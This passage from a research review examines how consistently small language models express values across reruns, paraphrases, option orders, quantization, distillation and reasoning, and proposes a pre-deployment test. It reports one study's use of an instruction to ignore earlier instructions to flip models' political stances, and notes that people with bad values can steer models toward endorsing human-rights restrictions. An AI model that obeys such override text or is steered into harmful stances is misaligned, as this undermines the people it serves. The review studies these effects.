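Larger models varied less, and the trend was statistically clear, but models above 400 billion parameters still had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points. Variation of about that size can be minor. For example, a model that rates an item 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. However, an average of 0.3 could also come from a few very unstable items among many stable ones, which would matter more.

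Tosato and colleagues infer that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. This inference seems too strong, partly because they do not compare the models with one person filling in the questionnaire repeatedly. They also note that the stability of larger models may be partly a ceiling effect. These models gave more extreme ratings, and a model that already rates an item close to 5 has little room to vary upwards.

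Size had a clearer effect on how models handled conversation history. Models under 50 billion parameters varied much more when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation than when each question stood alone, while the larger models varied less. Tests with isolated questions may therefore understate how much being small destabilizes an assistant that keeps a long history. The larger group had only four models, though. Its reported p-value is below 0.001, which the test used cannot produce from four data points, so the test presumably treated individual questions as the data points. The p-value is therefore weak evidence that other large models would behave the same way.

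The models included small versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both released in 2025, but not Gemma 4 or LFM3-1.7B from 2026. The exact figures may not hold for those newer models or for value questions.

Rewording also changes models' answers to questions unrelated to values or personality. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases checked for equivalent meaning. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but in the worst case 47% of paraphrase sets received conflicting answers. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a general weakness of language models, so unstable answers to value questions can be explained without assuming that the models' values are unsettled.

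Their results also show how a weak model can look stable. On one factual test, Qwen3-0.6B answered almost no questions correctly under any wording, so paraphrasing could hardly change whether it was correct. Comparisons of small and large models need to rule out this kind of stability.

### Closer to people, but not necessarily more stable

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) describes the effect of model size with a formula. The study covers 75 configurations, from 270 million to a trillion parameters, and counts the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two. Takemoto had each configuration choose whom a self-driving car should spare in thousands of dilemmas that varied nine factors, including age, species and the number of people.

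For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a model's choices on average. If a model spares a group 75% of the time when its members are young and 45% when they are elderly, the effect of age is 0.30. The nine effects for the model, m_i, and the nine for people, h_i, then give a distance:

D = √( Σ_i (m_i − h_i)² )

Across the configurations, this distance fell as a power of the number of parameters S:

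D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 21%, since 10^(−0.10) = 0.79. Halving the distance would take 2^10, or 1,024, times as many parameters, so a model with 8 billion would need about 8 trillion. Size accounts for only half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale, so many models are much closer to people, or further away, than their size predicts.

None of this measures stability. A model that always spares the elderly over the young, in every run and every wording, is perfectly stable but far from most people's choices. When people are divided, a model can also match them by being unstable. If people choose one of two groups 70% of the time, a model that picks that group at random with a probability of 70% matches them exactly, but it has a 97% chance of changing its answer to a given dilemma at least once in ten runs.

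Takemoto also observes that distance from human choices varies less around the trend among large models than among small ones, and describes this as more reliable moral judgment. This variation is between different models, so it suggests that a large model's distance from human choices is easier to predict, not that the model will repeat its answers.

Position bias could explain part of the trend. The new study generates scenarios with the method from Takemoto's earlier work, where Oh and Demberg found that the larger group was usually "Case 1". Small models often have stronger label biases, so if that imbalance remains, they may differ from people as much because of the labels as because of moral judgment.

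After controlling for model size, Takemoto found no sign that newer models' judgments were closer to people's. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to reveal gradual progress.

### Base models and tuned models

Tuning may make a model more stable by one measure and less stable by another. Moore and colleagues compared probabilities across related prompts and found base models more consistent than tuned ones. When Kovač and colleagues compared rankings of values across conversations, the chat version of LLaMa-2-70B was clearly more stable than the base version.

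The difference matters most for a model that spreads its probability almost evenly. The table compares a hypothetical base model of this kind with a hypothetical tuned model that has a clear preference. Divergence is Jensen-Shannon, calculated with base-2 logarithms.

| Model | First wording | Second wording | Divergence | Chance of the same answer to both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52% / 48% | 48% / 52% | 0.001 | 50% |
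| Tuned | 95% / 5% | 75% / 25% | 0.06 | 72.5% |

The base model is about fifty times more consistent than the tuned model when measured by divergence. But two people who each put one of the two wordings to the base model would get the same answer only half the time, and they would agree more often with the tuned model. The tuned model's ranking of values would also be more consistent, because the base model's ranking depends on tiny differences in score.

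Base models can also seem consistent because they tend to choose the first option. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B before training them further. In every set of opinion questions, each model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. With the options in a fixed order, such a model would seem almost perfectly consistent across paraphrases. Liu, Xu and colleagues rightly do not treat these answers as evidence of the models' values. Ceron and colleagues, who swapped the order of the answer labels, report that their base models gave no reliable answers.

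Tuning seems to make a model's answers depend more on the question, which is necessary for a meaningful preference. It also gives the model preferences that rewording the question can change. The comparison between base and tuned models has little practical value for anyone deploying a small model, since a base model is rarely a usable assistant.

### Two models of the same size with different training

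The rest of Liu, Xu and colleagues' study keeps model size fixed and changes only the training. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained the three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

Every model in the study started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Some then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both. DPO raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. In GRPO, a model generates several answers and learns from the rewards they receive.

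The trained models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. On reworded versions of the political party questions it was trained on, Llama-3.1-8B's answers were on average about 12 percentage points more one-sided than the training mixture. For example, a mixture with 70% Democratic answers might produce a model that sides with Democrats on 82% of the questions. The researchers report the same pattern when they use the full probabilities, so it cannot come entirely from taking only the most likely answer, which turns a 70% preference into the same choice every time.

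They then tried to push Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the other side. One method was an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Another scaled back the weight changes from the last training stage. The table gives the share of answers that switched, for models that had gone through two training stages and ended up siding with Democrats.

| Preference after the first stage | Preference after the last stage | Switched after the instruction | Switched after the weight change |
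|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% |

All these models have the same size and architecture and lean the same way, but the share of answers that switched to follow the instruction ranged from 2% to 39% across models. This is strong evidence that size does not determine stability. The last row also shows that resistance to one kind of pressure does not imply resistance to another. The models that had changed sides during training hardly ever followed the instruction, but they were the easiest to change back by altering their weights. A developer who fine-tunes a small model should therefore test it again afterwards, even if it had resisted every prompt.

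These switches occurred under deliberate pressure, so the figures are not comparable with flip rates over identical runs. The figures also come from one model and from questions that the training covered.

Fine-tuning a small model on opinions does not necessarily stop the order of the answer options from affecting its answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, answer like a member of a demographic group. One gives it a persona in the prompt, and the other, OpinionGPT, uses fine-tuned additions to the model. In every group, the average answer was higher with the options in their original order than with the scale reversed, which fits a preference for later options. The paper attributes this to the underlying model, perhaps to its small size, rather than to the fine-tuning. It has no larger model for comparison,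 so the role of size remains a guess. Reversing the scale for half of the samples reduced the bias in the averages.

### Quantization and distillation

Many small models are compressed versions of larger models. Quantization, one way of compressing a model, slightly changes the scores the model gives each option. Like rewording the question, it should therefore mostly affect value questions where the options have nearly equal scores.

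*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested this on social bias, which is related to values but not the same. One test describes two people without saying which of them did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score measures how far a model's answers lean towards a stereotype. The table shows results for one quantization method, AWQ, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

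| Bits per weight | Llama, knowledge test | Llama, bias score | Qwen, knowledge test | Qwen, bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not quantized | 63.1% | 3.8 | 79.7% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 62.0% | 5.7 | 79.9% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 64.8% | 7.0 | 78.7% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 42.6% | 13.0 | 74.6% | 2.2 |

When Llama was quantized to 4 bits, its score on the knowledge test rose slightly while its bias score nearly doubled. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change in bias. Qwen's bias score barely moved, so the effect depends on the model. It is unclear whether the difference in size is the reason.

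Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each test once with greedy decoding, so their results do not show whether quantized models answer less consistently. The most direct evidence on values comes from Kovač and colleagues, who compared Mixtral at full precision and at 4 bits and found that ipsative stability barely fell. But Mixtral is a large model, and single answers can change even when the ranking of values stays stable. Neither result shows how a 4-bit model on a phone would handle Tom's homework. A developer could find out by running every INVP scenario ten times on each of the quantized and unquantized versions and comparing the majority answers. Comparing two sets of runs on the unquantized version would provide a baseline.

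In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the answers of another model (the teacher). Liu, Xu and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B with opposite leanings as teachers. They trained students with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the teachers' answers to 5,000 ordinary test questions, some of which were school mathematics problems. None of these questions explicitly asked for an opinion, but every student leaned towards its teacher's side when it later answered the opinion questions.

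A developer therefore cannot assume that training data is neutral just because it contains only sums. The teachers in this study were designed to have unusually one-sided opinions, so an ordinary teacher may have a weaker effect. The study measured which side the students took but not how often they changed it, so a student could inherit its teacher's lean and still be much less consistent. Distillation may also reduce bias or toxicity. Marcuzzi and colleagues cite two older studies in which it did, but one used only BERT and RoBERTa, and its results may not apply to today's far larger models.

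### Reasoning before answering

Tosato and colleagues found that models' ratings on personality questions varied more with reasoning switched on. This held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and in comparisons within the DeepSeek and Claude families. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, ratings varied more as the reasoning effort increased.

At the same time, the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models generally became more certain of each answer. The study measures certainty by perplexity. For a single answer, this is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, so a value of 1 means complete certainty.

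Reasoning can make a model more certain of its answer and also make that answer vary more between runs, because the model computes the answer from the reasoning it has already written. Suppose that without reasoning a model chooses the talk with Tom 99.3% of the time. The chance that its answer changes within ten runs is then 6.5%. Suppose that with reasoning it argues for the talk in 80% of runs and for the ban in the other 20%, and then picks the action it has argued for 99.3% of the time. It is just as certain when it answers, but the chance of a change within ten runs rises to about 90%. A high probability on the final token therefore doesn't show that another run would reach the same conclusion.

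The temperature setting may exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Tosato and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for these comparisons because reasoning models work poorly at 0. At 0.6, an answer with reasoning involves far more random draws than a direct one. The comparison shows what users of such models would probably see, but it does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the extra randomness.

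In other studies, reasoning helped, especially in small models. Takemoto found that reasoning models were closer to human choices, with a smaller advantage in larger models. Takemoto does not explicitly give the unit for model size, but if it is billions of parameters, the statistical model's coefficients imply that reasoning cuts the distance from human choices by about 31% at 1 billion parameters, 22% at 8 billion and 10% at 100 billion. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be about the same improvement as a tenfold increase in size. Libovický's results for small models were less uniform. With random sampling, reasoning brought only three of the four closer to Americans' answers.

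Liu, Xu and colleagues found that reasoning also made models exaggerate the opinions in their training data less. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers sided with Democrats on clearly more than 70% of the questions without reasoning, but on roughly 70% when it reasoned first.

These findings concern closeness to people and balance between groups, so they do not contradict Tosato and colleagues' findings on stability. Liu, Xu and colleagues generated the reasoning with greedy decoding, so sampling did not decide which 30% of the answers went the other way. Something in each question must have changed the direction of the reasoning, possibly a detail as slight as the choice of words. If so, the same model would look better balanced across many questions but be less dependable when a user rewords any one of them.

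A developer has to decide whether the better answers that come with reasoning are worth the added variation. Taking a majority vote over several answers can reduce the variation while keeping some of the improvement. If a model reaches the same conclusion in 80% of its reasoned answers, the majority of five will reach it 94% of the time. Generating five answers takes five times as much computation, and reasoned answers are already longer, so this may be too slow for a phone. Voting also makes a model's usual answer more frequent without making it any better, so it helps only if the developer would accept that answer.

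## What stability means for control and trust

Du and colleagues argue that a model that contradicts itself on value questions loses its users' trust and behaves unpredictably once people rely on it. They also say a model is hard to control if it cannot consistently keep to human values, and they link this to the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Their results support some of these claims much better than others.

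### From unstable answers to loss of control

Unstable answers make a model harder to predict, but how much harder depends on what one wants to predict. If a model recommends the talk with Tom in 90% of runs, a developer can predict fairly accurately how many of 1,000 parents will get that advice, but not which ones. Even the predicted number may be wrong if parents word the question differently from the developer.

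Random variation also weakens testing. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt in 1% of runs, 100 test runs will miss it 37% of the time. One run would be enough if the model always answered the prompt the same way.

A system can be hard to predict and still be under control. For example, a developer can require confirmation before a calendar assistant cancels anything, whichever appointment the model ranks higher. This kind of limit helps much less when the model only gives advice, because the harm depends on what the user does with the advice.

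The claim about trust depends on users noticing the contradictions. Most people ask a question once and never see the answer another run would have given. Moore and colleagues cite a finding by Krügel and colleagues that inconsistent advice from a language model can affect people's moral judgment. If people tend to follow whichever answer they get, the problem is that they trust the model too much.

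The claim about AGI has the weakest support. The four small models answered questions but took no real actions. Stability also would not remove the risk, since a system that consistently pursued a harmful aim could be more dangerous than one whose choices varied. Du and colleagues warn that people could misuse findings like theirs to build models that express predetermined values.

### Stable, steerable and good answers

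A model is steerable if it readily changes the values it expresses when instructed to. Three imaginary advisers on Tom's homework illustrate how steerability, stability and good answers can each occur without the other two.

| Adviser | Stable | Steerable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends locking Tom in his room, whatever his parents ask for | Yes | No | No |
| Defends any punishment the prompt favours, however cruel, and otherwise picks one at random | No | Yes | No |
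| Picks at random between the talk and the firm rule, and ignores what the parents value | No | No | Yes |

The last adviser is good only if both actions are reasonable. Even then, it can be unfair, because it treats similar families differently for no reason. Moore and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, because a model also needs the right values.

Moore and colleagues found that the large models they tested were fairly stable but not steerable. They added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to items from a shorter version of Schwartz's questionnaire. In a steerable model, the name of the value an item measures should affect the answer more than the names of other values, but unrelated names had more influence.

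A single added word is a weak instruction, though, and newer models respond well to clearer ones. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), an explicit instruction moved the chosen value to first place in all 20 combinations of model and value, including power and hedonism, which the models had ranked low. The test covered only GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, so it is weak evidence about small models. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found large differences in steerability among ten models, but the smallest of known size had 14 billion parameters. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, steered a version of Wizard-Vicuna, an older open chat model, with a prompt that described the desired values. They also provide a way to score how much of a given value a prompt adds, which a developer could reuse on a small model.

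Steerability can make a model's answers worse, because people with bad values can steer it too. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models scenarios in which a government restricts a human right. The models' support for the restrictions shifted substantially depending on whether the prompt told them to defend individual rights or government authority.

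Samway and colleagues also compared the models with four people on 20 scenarios. No model differed significantly from the people when it picked a number on a scale, but nine of the eleven did when they wrote an answer, mostly by supporting restrictions more. The human sample is very small, but the result suggests that a developer who checks a model's values only with multiple-choice questions could miss a problem in its written advice.

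A model can be both stable and steerable, because the two properties concern different changes to the prompt. A calendar assistant should put family first if its user asks it to, but not because the options appear in a different order. It also shouldn't change its priorities because of instructions in an email it reads. A developer therefore has to decide whose instructions count before measuring steerability.

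### When variation is wanted

Some uses need varied answers. Moore and colleagues give the example of filling a simulated social media platform with users, who should not all hold the same opinions. If 60% of parents prefer the talk with Tom, a model that represents parents should recommend it in about 60% of runs, so even a perfect simulation would have a very high flip rate. But that 60% should stay the same even if someone rewords the question or swaps the options.

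This could excuse some of the random variation in small models, but not Llama-3-8B's preference for the second option, because parents' opinions about discipline don't depend on the order in which a program lists two actions.

Kovač and colleagues argue that role-play needs values to vary between characters but not between topics. For ordinary advice, random variation represents disagreement poorly because each user sees only one answer. An answer that explains both options would represent it better.

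### Whether stated confidence gives a warning

Users could cope with unstable answers if a model's confidence scores showed which ones were unreliable. Du and colleagues asked for a confidence score with every choice, and most averages fell between about 0.7 and 0.8. On PVQ40, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B all averaged 0.77, although GLM4-9B changed its answer on every item and Qwen2.5-7B on only about half.

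Confidence was not much better at showing which of a model's own answers were stable. On the original prompts, its correlations with repetition consistency ranged from −0.36 to 0.30, so it accounted for at most 13% of the variation. On the altered prompts, all but three of the correlations were about as weak. The exceptions came after changes to the answer options on INVP, where the correlations were 0.99 and 0.91 for Mistral-7B's choices of value and action, and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B's choices of value. Mistral-7B's choices changed between runs on fewer than 2% of those questions, so there was little instability for its confidence to predict.

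The weak correlations are not very surprising, because the prompt asked how firm the model was in its choice, not how likely it was to repeat that choice. Someone can find a dilemma difficult and still resolve it the same way every time. But a user who sees "0.8" will probably take it as a sign of reliability.

Du and colleagues find strong correlations more often when they compare confidence with robustness to altered prompts, with values ranging from −0.97 to 0.92. They do not report how many data points each correlation uses, but if each altered version supplied one point, there would be only three to five.

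The figures for Llama-3-8B's choices of action allow a rough check. After the three changes to the options, the model kept 36%, 44.6% and 87% of its choices, with average confidence scores of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.79. These pairs have a correlation of 0.92. Du and colleagues report 0.86, and rounding in the published confidence scores is enough to explain the difference.

With so few points, extreme correlations often arise by chance. The next table assumes that confidence and robustness are unrelated and normally distributed.

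| Number of points | Chance of a correlation beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 4% |

Du and colleagues report 36 of these correlations, 12 for each kind of alteration. About five would fall beyond ±0.9 by chance, and only three do. The extreme values are therefore not evidence that confidence predicts robustness or a lack of it.

Du and colleagues report that Mistral-7B, GLM4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B also tended to become more confident when another copy of the same model argued against their answer. They compare this with the way people defend their views when challenged. On INVP, GLM4-9B's average confidence in its choice of value was 0.80 without persuasion and 0.88 during it. But conversations seem to have ended when the model changed its answer, so the later rounds would include only cases in which it had kept its answer. The model could also see its earlier answers and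 may have become more certain by repeating them. Either way, a rise in confidence after an objection does not show that the model weighed the objection.

At least for GLM4-9B, confidence predicted resistance to persuasion somewhat better than it predicted repetition, with correlations of 0.56 on PVQ40 and 0.53 for actions on INVP. The correlations were about zero for Qwen2.5-7B's INVP choices.

A better check for users is to ask again in a new conversation, with the options in the opposite order. If the answers differ, the model has no firm preference. Matching answers are only weak evidence of stability, because a model choosing at random between two options would give the same answer both times in half of cases.

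### Stability by value

Du and colleagues' results for PVQ40 offer little hope that some values are reliably more stable than others. If some were, a developer could also keep a model away from the unstable ones. In the table, spread is the average standard deviation of ten ratings, and the paraphrase columns show how many majority ratings stayed the same.

| Model | Smallest spread | Largest spread | Most kept after paraphrases | Fewest kept after paraphrases |
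|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | Achievement, 0.62 | Self-direction, 0.98 | Power, 60% | Benevolence, 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | Benevolence, 0.10 | Power and achievement, 0.64 | Tradition, 50% | Stimulation, 0% |
| Mistral-7B | All values, 0 | All values, 0 | Benevolence, 90% | Stimulation, 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Power, 0.20 | Self-direction, 0.60 | Power, 80% | Hedonism, 33% |

Achievement was the most stable value for GLM4-9B across runs but one of the two least stable for Llama-3-8B. Benevolence was most stable under paraphrasing in Mistral-7B and least stable in GLM4-9B. Some of these figures rest on very few questions. PVQ40 has only three items each for power, hedonism and stimulation, so a single unusual item can move one of those values several places in the ranking.

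Value ratings that stay stable when a question is paraphrased may still change under persuasion. Mistral-7B kept 90% of its benevolence ratings after paraphrasing, but it lasted an average of only two rounds of persuasion on benevolence, tied with stimulation for its lowest average. GLM4-9B's ratings for power were its most stable under paraphrasing and its least stable under persuasion. Qwen2.5-7B's persuasion results by value are not usable because its format errors count as zero rounds. Its average of zero for hedonism means that persuasion never began.

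Developers also cannot infer a model's most stable values from its favourite ones, because the relationship between preference and stability appears to differ between models. In Du and colleagues' published rankings, the rank correlation between preference and stability across runs is about 0.6 for Llama-3-8B, −0.1 for GLM4-9B and −0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B was most consistent about the values it rated lowest, such as power and conformity. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only ten values.

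On INVP, Llama-3-8B was most consistent when it chose between achievement and power. On PVQ40, its ratings of those two values varied most, so the stability of its judgments about a particular value does not carry over from one test to the other either.

### What each remedy can fix

Majority voting reduces random variation. If a model gives its usual answer in 70% of runs, a majority vote over five runs will produce that answer about 84% of the time. Voting helps much less when the options are almost tied, since an answer given in 55% of runs would win only about 59% of the votes.

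Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make position bias worse. Suppose a model has no preference between two actions but picks the second one listed 70% of the time. A vote over five runs with a fixed order picks it 84% of the time. If two users' software lists the actions in opposite orders, their chance of getting the same action falls from 42% with single answers to 27% with voting.

Running half of the votes in each order prevents this, and the software can ask the user when the vote is tied or close. To make the answers robust to rewording, the votes would also need to use different wordings, and on an offline phone the small model would have to write the paraphrases itself.

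Training can make the model itself less sensitive to wording. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that both versions led to the same option. The questions all had right answers. For each one, Choi calculated the model's accuracy on three wordings, with the options in eight random orders, and took the standard deviation across the wordings. The consistency score is

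XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

so a rise of one point halves the spread. The table converts the scores back into spreads, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Knowledge, accuracy | Knowledge, spread | Maths, accuracy | Maths, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.22 → 0.16 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.15 → 0.16 |
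| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.045 → 0.035 |

Training made all three models more consistent on knowledge questions. On maths, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral-7B became slightly less consistent but more accurate. Llama's gains may be partly an artefact of question selection. Choi chose questions on which the untrained Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent, so almost any change to the model could make it look more consistent on them.

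It is unclear how well this would work for value questions. The measure depends on right answers, since a model that gave a different wrong answer to each wording would count as perfectly consistent. A developer could instead train the model to give its own majority answer to every paraphrase, but this would also make any arbitrary leaning stable, so someone would first have to decide which answers should be stable.

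Activation steering changes the values a model expresses without retraining it. It adjusts the list of numbers, h, that a layer of the model computes for each token. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses the following rule on Qwen2.5-7B:

h ← h + (α − u·h)u

Here u is a direction associated with preferring one value to another, and u·h measures how far h already points that way. The rule replaces this amount with a fixed number, α, for every token. Using directions derived from other pairs of values shifted the judged trade-off by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 3.2 for random directions. But some random directions also caused large changes. Strong steering made the text less coherent, and *Model vs. User* likewise found that the text got worse as steering got stronger.

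Steering could make answers more stable by separating options that were nearly tied. If it raised one option's lead from 0.2 to 2.2 at a temperature of 1, the model would choose that option 90% of the time instead of 55%. In principle, a fixed α could also cancel some of the effect of wording. Both possibilities are untested because the steering studies measured how far values shifted, not how often answers changed.

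Steering can also have side effects. *Steering Geometry* (2026) found that some steering methods reached the target value about as well as others but changed related values unpredictably. A developer who increases the value a model places on security could therefore also change how it weighs tradition or self-direction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which included small Qwen and Llama models, found that steering had less effect on values that a model already expressed strongly, such as benevolence.

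| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of zero | Most random variation | Sensitivity to wording and order |
| Majority vote | Random variation, unless the options are nearly tied | Position bias, which it can strengthen |
| Balanced option orders | Position bias, on average | Sensitivity to wording |
| Vote over several wordings | Some sensitivity to wording | Position bias, unless the orders are balanced |
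| Training on paraphrases | Sensitivity to wording, on questions with right answers | Whether the stable answer is a good one |
| Steering or training on values | Which value the model favours | Possibly unstable answers and side effects on other values |

A fixed rule may be better than any of these for decisions that recur often. If a user always wants family dinners to come before client calls, ordinary software can apply that rule without a new judgment from a language model each time.

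### A test before deployment

A general reliability test would not be enough for these decisions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for agents, but it excludes value alignment, and the measures mostly score whether a task succeeds. One measure divides accuracy on paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals. An agent that solved half of the tasks under each wording would get a perfect score even if it solved a different half each time. For value questions, a developer has to compare the answers directly.

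The test should use about 100 realistic scenarios from the model's intended job, with the same quantized version, sampling settings and instructions that users will get.

| Part | Procedure for each scenario | Answers in total | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Original prompt, ten runs | 1,000 | Chance that two runs agree |
| Wording and order | Five paraphrases in both option orders, one run each | 1,000 | Share that match the original majority, separately for each order |
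| Free text | Five short texts | 500 | Share on each side, share without a stance, and match with the listed choices |
| Proper changes | One added fact that matters, and one instruction to favour a value | 200 | Share that change in the intended direction |

The 2,700 answers would take less than four hours on one machine at five seconds each. Human reviewers should check that the paraphrases keep the meaning, and label a sample of the free-text answers to test the judge. If the model will be used in long conversations, part of the test should present the scenarios after an ordinary chat.

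The chance that two runs agree comes from counting pairs of answers. If n runs include n_c answers for option c, then

agreement = Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

A split of nine to one gives 72/90, or 80%. The baseline for the paraphrases comes from the same ten runs. It is how often a single answer to the original prompt matches the majority answer to that prompt.

None of these figures measures whether the answers are good. Several people should rate each possible action as acceptable or unacceptable before they see what the model chose. The report should list every unacceptable answer instead of only giving an average, since a 99% success rate can hide one very harmful choice. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason. For agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends examining everything the agent does during a task, not only the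 final result. For example, a calendar assistant might choose the right appointment but send the client a message the user never approved.

The results should also come with a margin of error based on the number of scenarios, because ten answers to the same scenario are not ten independent tests. If the usual answer stays the same after a paraphrase in 90 of 100 scenarios, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. If none of the 100 scenarios produces an unacceptable answer, as many as 3% of all scenarios could still produce one.

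The developer can then sort the scenarios by the model's answers. Where the answers are stable and acceptable, the model can decide alone. Where they vary but are all acceptable, the software can ask the user or apply a fixed rule. Where any answer is unacceptable, the model should not decide. The developer should repeat the test after every change to the model, its quantization or its instructions.
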